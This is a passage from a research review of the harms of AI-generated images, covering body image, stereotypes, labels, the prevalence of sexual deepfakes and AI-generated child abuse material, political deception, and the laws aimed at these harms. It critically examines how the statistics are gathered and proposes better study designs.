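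The evidence on children is weaker still. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* compares 302 children in Mexico by their exposure to generative AI. Average body satisfaction was 3.0 with low exposure, 2.7 with medium and 2.1 with high. The paper reports that exposure accounts for 9% of the variation, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 17%, so some of the figures must be wrong. Even correct figures would not show that exposure lowers body satisfaction, since children who are unhappy with their looks may be more likely to make flattering pictures of themselves.

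Such self-portraits might affect people differently from pictures of influencers. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, a review of research on AI-enhanced pictures of oneself, suggests that an improved version of one's own face is an especially powerful comparison because it is personal and may seem attainable. This hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it would require randomly assigning people to see either an enhanced picture of themselves or a picture of an equally attractive stranger.

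Older research suggests caution about how lasting these effects are. PsyPost's *Repeatedly viewing underweight women doesn’t alter women’s body satisfaction* describes a trial using photographs of real women in which researchers had altered the women's size. Participants who repeatedly saw thinner bodies came to prefer a thinner ideal, but the trial did not reliably change how they saw their own size. Generated influencers might likewise change what viewers admire without changing how they feel about themselves, or change the two at different speeds.

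### Labels

A common proposal is to label generated images so that viewers can discount them. In the experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues, some participants were told that AI had made the faces and others that an artist had. The estimates did not differ significantly between the two groups. The women in *Filtering Trust* lost body satisfaction whether or not they knew that the influencers were generated, and those who knew also lost more trust in technology.

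Viewers may often recognise generated faces without a label. In a separate test, people correctly identified the eight generated faces from the hiring experiment in 79% of judgements. Participants in the hiring experiment did not have to say which faces were real, but many probably suspected that some were generated, and the average effect still occurred.

Labeling advice as AI-generated can even increase its influence. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad and then saw an AI model's answer. When the model disagreed, they changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it was an AI, but 17% if they believed it was another person. This task had a right answer, and participants may have expected a computer to get it right. A label on a picture of a doctor probably doesn't suggest expertise in the same way.

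These results suggest that labels do little about stereotypes and beauty standards, perhaps because a viewer can know that a person does not exist and still compare herself with that person. Labels are still useful in other cases, since viewers can learn from them that a politician never said something or that a nude is fake.

### From one session to daily life

The hiring experiment and the three studies of stereotypes measured the effect of a short exposure. People encounter generated images for years, so the effect in daily life could be much larger. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with happy and sad faces, participants' initial answers became more biased over time. They called 51% of the groups "more sad" in the first block of trials with the AI model and 61% in the last, although the correct figure was 50%.

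The effect could also be smaller outside the laboratory, where people see generated faces alongside relatives, colleagues and strangers, and so constantly see what real people look like. Participants in the hiring experiment saw a generated face on eight of 20 profiles, and showing more generated faces did not produce a detectably larger effect. An effect that fades within an hour would matter little unless people saw another generated image before making an important decision.

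In their second study, Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more often also agreed more with stereotypes about male brilliance, with a correlation of 0.19. Surveys like this cannot show whether the generators influenced people's views or whether people with those views are keener on the technology.

A randomised field experiment lasting several months could close this gap. With participants' consent, an app would replace some pictures in their social media feeds. One group would see typical generated people, sampled without regard to looks. A second would see generated people whose gender and ethnicity matched the real population. A third would see photographs of real people, matched to the first group's pictures for attractiveness, gender and ethnicity. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the demographic skew, and comparing the first and third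 would isolate the effect of the images being generated. Varying the number of replaced pictures would show whether the effect builds up.

The researchers would measure the effects through tasks with no obvious connection to the feed, such as rating real job applicants, and measure them again weeks after the replacement had stopped. Short questions on participants' phones could track body satisfaction during the day. In *The impact of viewing thinness and fitness transformation images*, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this kind of questioning with 137 young Chinese women after randomly assigning them to one of four types of image. The images were not AI-generated, but the method would work equally well for images that are.

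Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

participants. For an effect of 0.3, that is about 175 people per group, close to the size of the groups in the hiring experiment. For an effect of 0.1, which could still matter across a whole population, it is 1,570 per group, or about 4,700 people in all. The control group would not be untouched either, because by late 2026 nearly everyone with a phone has already seen generated faces. The experiment would measure the effect of seeing more or fewer of them, which is also what a developer or regulator can still change.

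## Surveys and counts of deliberate abuse

A fake nude can hurt the person it depicts even if every viewer knows that it is fake. Researchers who study deliberate abuse therefore focus more on measuring how common it is than on proving harm. They either ask people whether it has happened to them or count the resulting images, model files and reports. The totals can differ by a factor of thousands because a survey estimates how many people were affected, while a hotline counts only the reports it receives.

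### Adults who say it has happened to them

The widest survey of adults covered 16,693 people in ten countries in mid-2023. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, report that 22.6% of respondents said that since they turned 18 someone had taken, stolen or shared a nude or sexual image of them without permission, threatened to share one, or digitally altered a picture to show them nude or in a sexual way. The last of these had happened to 8.0%.

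The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a much lower figure from the same survey, giving 2.2% as the share of people of whom someone had generated intimate images. That figure covers any victimisation through "deepfake pornography", which the survey limited to videos. In the survey, 1.2% said that somebody had created a deepfake of them. A woman whose colleague had turned her holiday photograph into a fake nude would therefore count towards the 8.0% but not the 2.2%. The 8.0% also includes pictures made with ordinary photo-editing software, so the rate for AI-generated still images could be anywhere below that, and it has probably changed since 2023. None of these figures include fake nudes that the subjects never found out about.

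Men reported altered images more often than women did (9.4% against 6.6%), although women and girls are the majority in nearly every count of the images themselves. This may be partly because the question covered pranks as well as abuse. One Australian man described his experience, which may have involved any of the five kinds of abuse, as army friends "having a laugh". Across all five, men were more likely to call the experience funny or flattering. Women were 69% more likely than men to report damage to their mental health, and twice as likely to say that the perpetrator had abused them in other ways too. The rates count every case equally, however serious, so they are a poor measure of how the harm is distributed.

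Of the victims, 30.9% had told nobody about the abuse. 38.8% had reported it to the police, a website, a search engine or an online safety agency, so official statistics would miss most of these cases even if every agency kept perfect records.

Surveys of attitudes and of perpetrators suggest why some abusers see little reason to stop. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a newer survey, by Umbach and others, of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Turner's *One in Four See No Issue with Sexual Deepfakes, Police Survey Finds* reports that in a British survey commissioned by the police, one person in four either saw nothing wrong with making and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent or felt neutral about it. Some of the neutral answers may have come from people who had never thought about the question.

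### Adapters that depict real people

Some of the abuse leaves public evidence before anyone makes an image, because people share adapters on the websites that host open-weight models. An adapter is a small add-on file that teaches an existing model a particular person, style or subject. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) examined the descriptions attached to thousands of these files on two popular sites and found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants, many of them adapters, that depicted identifiable people. Of these variants, 96%, or more than 33,000, depicted women.

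This is a count of files, so it does not measure the number of victims or sexual images. Several people may upload files depicting the same actress, and one file can produce any number of pictures or none. Many of the descriptions, but not all, signalled that the file was meant for intimate images. The study still shows that depicting a real woman without her consent had become a routine use of these sites, although their rules forbade it.

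*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 items on an anonymous forum where users request and exchange sexual fakes, and found that 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities. Earlier studies had put that share at 4.7%. Cui and colleagues interpret the difference as a shift from public figures towards people in the users' own social circles. But the earlier studies looked at model-sharing sites and dedicated platforms, where people share files with strangers, who tend to want files depicting famous people. Much of the gap could come from this difference in where the studies looked. To show a shift over time, researchers would have to count the same forum twice, some years apart. The 55.8% figure is still alarming, because private people have no publicist or lawyer watching for such images.

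Adapters also make it harder to separate integration from use, because someone who runs an open-weight model with an adapter both combines the components and generates the image. The person who made the adapter also did a little of the data stage's work, by collecting photographs of one woman and training on them. Once the adapter is public, thousands of others can use it without repeating that work.

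When someone makes an abusive image with an adapter, responsibility is spread among the developer who released the original model, the maker of the adapter, the site that hosts it and the person who generates the image. Nobody can change the system for all users, as one company could when people used X's Grok chatbot to undress strangers in images. Cleaner training data would not help much, since Creţu and colleagues found that people can restore to an open-weight model what its developers had filtered out. The hosting site is one of the few places where anyone can still intervene before the images exist, but deleting a file there does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded.

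### Surveys of children and teenagers

The largest estimate for children comes from household surveys in 11 countries by UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and INTERPOL. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) reports that images of at least 1.2 million children were manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes in the previous year. In some of the countries, 1 child in 25 was affected. The researchers interviewed a nationally representative sample of children aged 12 to 17 in each country and scaled up the answers, so the 1.2 million is an estimate rather than a count of known cases.

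The American non-profit Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 about fake nudes for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). One in 17 said they had been victims and one in eight knew a victim, according to FOX 13's *AI deepfake pornography targeting teens is rising, new survey warns*. The first figure, about 6%, is not directly comparable with UNICEF's 4% in the worst-affected countries, because UNICEF asked about a single year and Thorn's respondents included adults up to age 20, who had had more years in which they could have been targeted.

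The one-in-eight figure indicates how many young people know a victim, but it is a poor guide to how many are victims themselves. If a boy makes a fake nude of one girl in a class of 30, the other 29 can all truthfully say they know a victim.

In a 2026 survey of 1,314 American teenagers, nearly one in five said they had made sexual AI images or knew somebody who had. Nearly two-thirds of that group said the images involved people they knew personally (Fowler, *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know*), so at most about 13% of all the teenagers surveyed reported images of people they knew. The survey also found that 44% had seen such content, but this figure doesn't measure exposure to abuse of real people, because the content described in the full report (Common Sense Media, 2026) also includes pictures of fictional characters.

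Thorn's newest annual survey, *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), reports that 45% of teenagers had had some kind of online sexual experience. This total combines fake nudes with sexual messages, requests for pictures, images that teenagers took and shared themselves, and extortion, so it is not a rate for deepfakes. The survey does show that these problems overlap. Of the teenagers who had made or shared deepfake nudes or had faced sexual extortion, 67% had also had other sexual interactions online, often requests for nudes or sexual messages.

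Small errors matter a great deal when an experience is rare. Suppose that 2% of children have really been victims, and that 1% of the others misunderstand the question and say yes. The survey then finds

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

which is about half as high again as the truth. Shame works in the opposite direction, particularly in a household survey that also involves a parent. Nobody knows which error is larger here, so the surveys are best read as showing that a few children in a hundred are affected. That is already far more than any hotline has recorded.

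### Webpages, reports, images and victims

Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) finds CSAM online and has it removed. Its figures for AI-generated material have produced very different headlines, depending on what it counted:

| What the IWF counted | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos, 2024 and 2025 | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Webpages, first halves of 2024 and 2025 | 42 | 210 | +400% |
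| Reports, 2024 and 2025 | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Images and videos together, 2024 and 2025 | about 7,000 | 8,029 | about +15% |
| Still images, 2024 and 2025 | about 7,000 | 4,586 | about −34% |

The webpage figures come from The Japan Times and most of the others from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The two figures of about 7,000 are inferred from the IWF's total of 15,036 images and videos for the two years, which leaves roughly 7,000 for 2024. Only 13 of those were videos.

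The number of reports more than doubled while the number of still images fell by about a third, which is possible because one report may lead to a single picture or to hundreds. The IWF suggests that some offenders moved from images to videos as open video models became available, though it does not record this. It also warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and on what the public sends in. Those factors probably don't explain all of the rise in videos, because the rise is so large, but a percentage calculated from 13 videos is not very informative.

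*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF then found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would also be well above that of 2024. The 2025 decline in still images therefore did not continue, although the 40% increase is measured from that year's low count.

AI-generated pictures made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated pictures. The same child can appear in many pictures, and some show victims of earlier abuse whom offenders have put into new scenes. These new pictures harm those victims further but do not increase the number of victims.

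Reports from children come closer to counting people. British under-18s can use a service called Report Remove to have nude images of themselves taken down, and since 2025 they have been able to say that they think an image is fake. They said this in 397 reports in 2025 and 420 in the first six months of 2026, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026). In 268 of the 420 cases, analysts confirmed that the images were illegal. The attribution to AI relies on the child's belief, and the category includes other kinds of editing. The increase may also be partly because more children know about the new option on the form.

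### A million reports without a generated image

American companies send their reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. Reports with a link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Taken at face value, this is a 22-fold increase in one year. NCMEC's own breakdown of the 2025 reports gives a different picture:

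| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI division, with no actionable information | 1.1 million |
| Using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, no text prompt included | more than 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | more than 133,000 |
| Attempts to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
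| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |

Amazon scanned its training data for AI models and reported every match with a database of known abuse images. In the first half of 2025 it sent about 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-linked reports, and by its own account none of them concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* recounts that newspapers and a press release for a Senate bill had treated the total as a flood of generated images. Amazon later said that it had deliberately set its scanner to be over-inclusive, which produced many false positives, so some of the reports involved no abuse material.

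The confusion came partly from a form with one checkbox marked "Generative AI". A company could tick it for a generated image, for a prompt that produced nothing, or for an old photograph in a training set. The last case belongs to the data stage. A developer that checks its training data for abuse images is doing what LAION failed to do before publishing its dataset, but reports from these checks produced statistics that made the developer's products look uniquely dangerous.

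Excluding Amazon's, the CyberTipline received more than 400,000 AI-linked reports in 2025, a figure that EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) attributes to the research institute Childlight. That is about six times the 2024 total. It is also about 2% of the year's 21.3 million reports of all kinds, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops* (2026).

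Companies also fail to flag AI-generated material. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies had labelled just over 11,000. The same statistics can therefore understate the problem in some places as well as overstate it in others.

NCMEC knows of more than 275 children depicted in generated abuse material in 2024 and 2025. UNICEF's survey estimate for 11 countries is over 4,000 times as large. The two figures are compatible because most fake nudes shared between classmates never reach NCMEC, and many of the files it does receive show children nobody has identified.

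The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = acts of abuse × share that somebody detects × reports per detected act

If the abuse increases by 20% and better scanning doubles the share that companies detect, reports rise by 140%. Reports can also fall while abuse grows, for instance if offenders move to models on their own computers, which no company scans. The increase in AI-linked reports, the rise in videos counted by the IWF and the growing number of British children asking for help come from different sources that count in different ways. Together they are strong evidence that the abuse is increasing, but how fast is unknown.

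### Deceptive images and their political effects

Pictures meant to deceive are harder still to count, because successful deceptions go unreported. Researchers have mostly relied on fact-checkers and journalists to find them. Dufour and colleagues (2024), in *AMMeBa*, had people classify the images in a large collection of fact-checked claims. Generated images were rare until early 2023 and then quickly became common. But when the data ended in November 2023, most of the images still involved simpler tricks, above all pairing a real photograph with a false description. The true share of generated images was probably lower than the data suggest, because fact-checkers choose what to check and a striking new kind of fake attracts them.

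*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal et al., 2024) collected about 200 reported incidents from January 2023 to March 2024, covering text, sound and video as well as images. Attempts to influence public opinion were the most common, and most cases required little technical skill. Like other collections of incidents, this one shows what people tried but not how often.

Sceptics doubt that such images change much in politics. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and the deceptive ones would have cost little to make without AI. They argue that the supply of false pictures never limited political misinformation, because people share fakes that support what they already believe, and an old photograph with a new caption works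 just as well. Dufour and colleagues' results fit this argument, and a count of fakes is no evidence against it, because even a large number of fakes may not change any votes. The argument is weaker for a picture that appears hours before a vote or during a riot, when nobody has time to check it. It also doesn't apply to fraud, which can succeed if a single victim believes the picture.

Generated images could damage politics by driving people out of it. Euronews' *Virtual rape, AI and deepfakes are silencing women in public life* (2026) reports on a late-2025 survey of more than 640 journalists, activists and other women in public roles, from 119 countries. Six per cent had been the subject of deepfakes or manipulated images. That is about 40 women, too few to compare countries, and the survey could not reach women who had already left public life. Twice as many (12%) had had personal images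 shared without their consent, so abuse using real photographs is still more common. However, someone can generate an intimate image of a woman even if she has never taken one.

Extortion partly belongs in this category because it also relies on a false picture. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude, so the offender generated one and used it as blackmail. The child knows the picture is fake, but the threat still works if the picture seems likely to fool the child's friends.

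Convincing fakes also help people deny the truth. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that some offenders now claim genuine recordings of abuse are AI-generated. A count of fake images would miss this harm because the recordings are real.

### Laws against the images and the tools

Takedown duties apply after someone has published an image. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including generated ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. This could help a victim quickly if she finds the image and can complete the request form. Research cited in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) found that platforms' reporting processes were often opaque, hostile and ineffective.

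Bans on nudification tools, such as those in Minnesota and the EU, are meant to prevent abusive images from being made. They are easiest to apply to an app whose only purpose is to undress people, and harder to apply to a general image model with an adapter. Britain has gone further for images of children by making it illegal to adapt a model to create child sexual abuse material or to distribute such a model. Developing one can bring up to five years in prison. The law covers the person who makes the model even if the police never find an image, but it does not protect adult women.

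Testing models before release would be an even earlier safeguard. But a researcher who shows that a model can produce child abuse images has normally committed a crime, so Creţu and colleagues had to use a harmless subject in their experiments. The British government plans to let designated bodies run such tests lawfully. The IWF welcomes this but points out that companies have no legal duty to test their models or share the results.

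There is very little evidence on whether these laws work. In the ten-country survey, Denmark, the Netherlands and Poland had no specific law against image-based sexual abuse in 2023, and between 13.6% and 17.6% of people there had experienced it. The rates were between 24.2% and 29.8% in Australia, Mexico and the United States, which had laws or were preparing them. The laws are unlikely to have caused the abuse. Countries with more of it may legislate sooner, and people may be more willing to call it abuse where it is a crime. But the comparison provides no evidence that a law by itself deters many offenders.

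Action against individual services has had mixed results too. A major deepfake pornography site closed in 2025, and Meta has sued the company behind a network of nudification apps. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites reporting by Indicator that such apps still reach millions of people.

The new bans begin on different dates in different places, so researchers could ask the same survey questions before and after each ban, in places with and without one, and compare the changes. Counting reports would be a bad substitute, because a takedown law that victims trust should lead to more reports.
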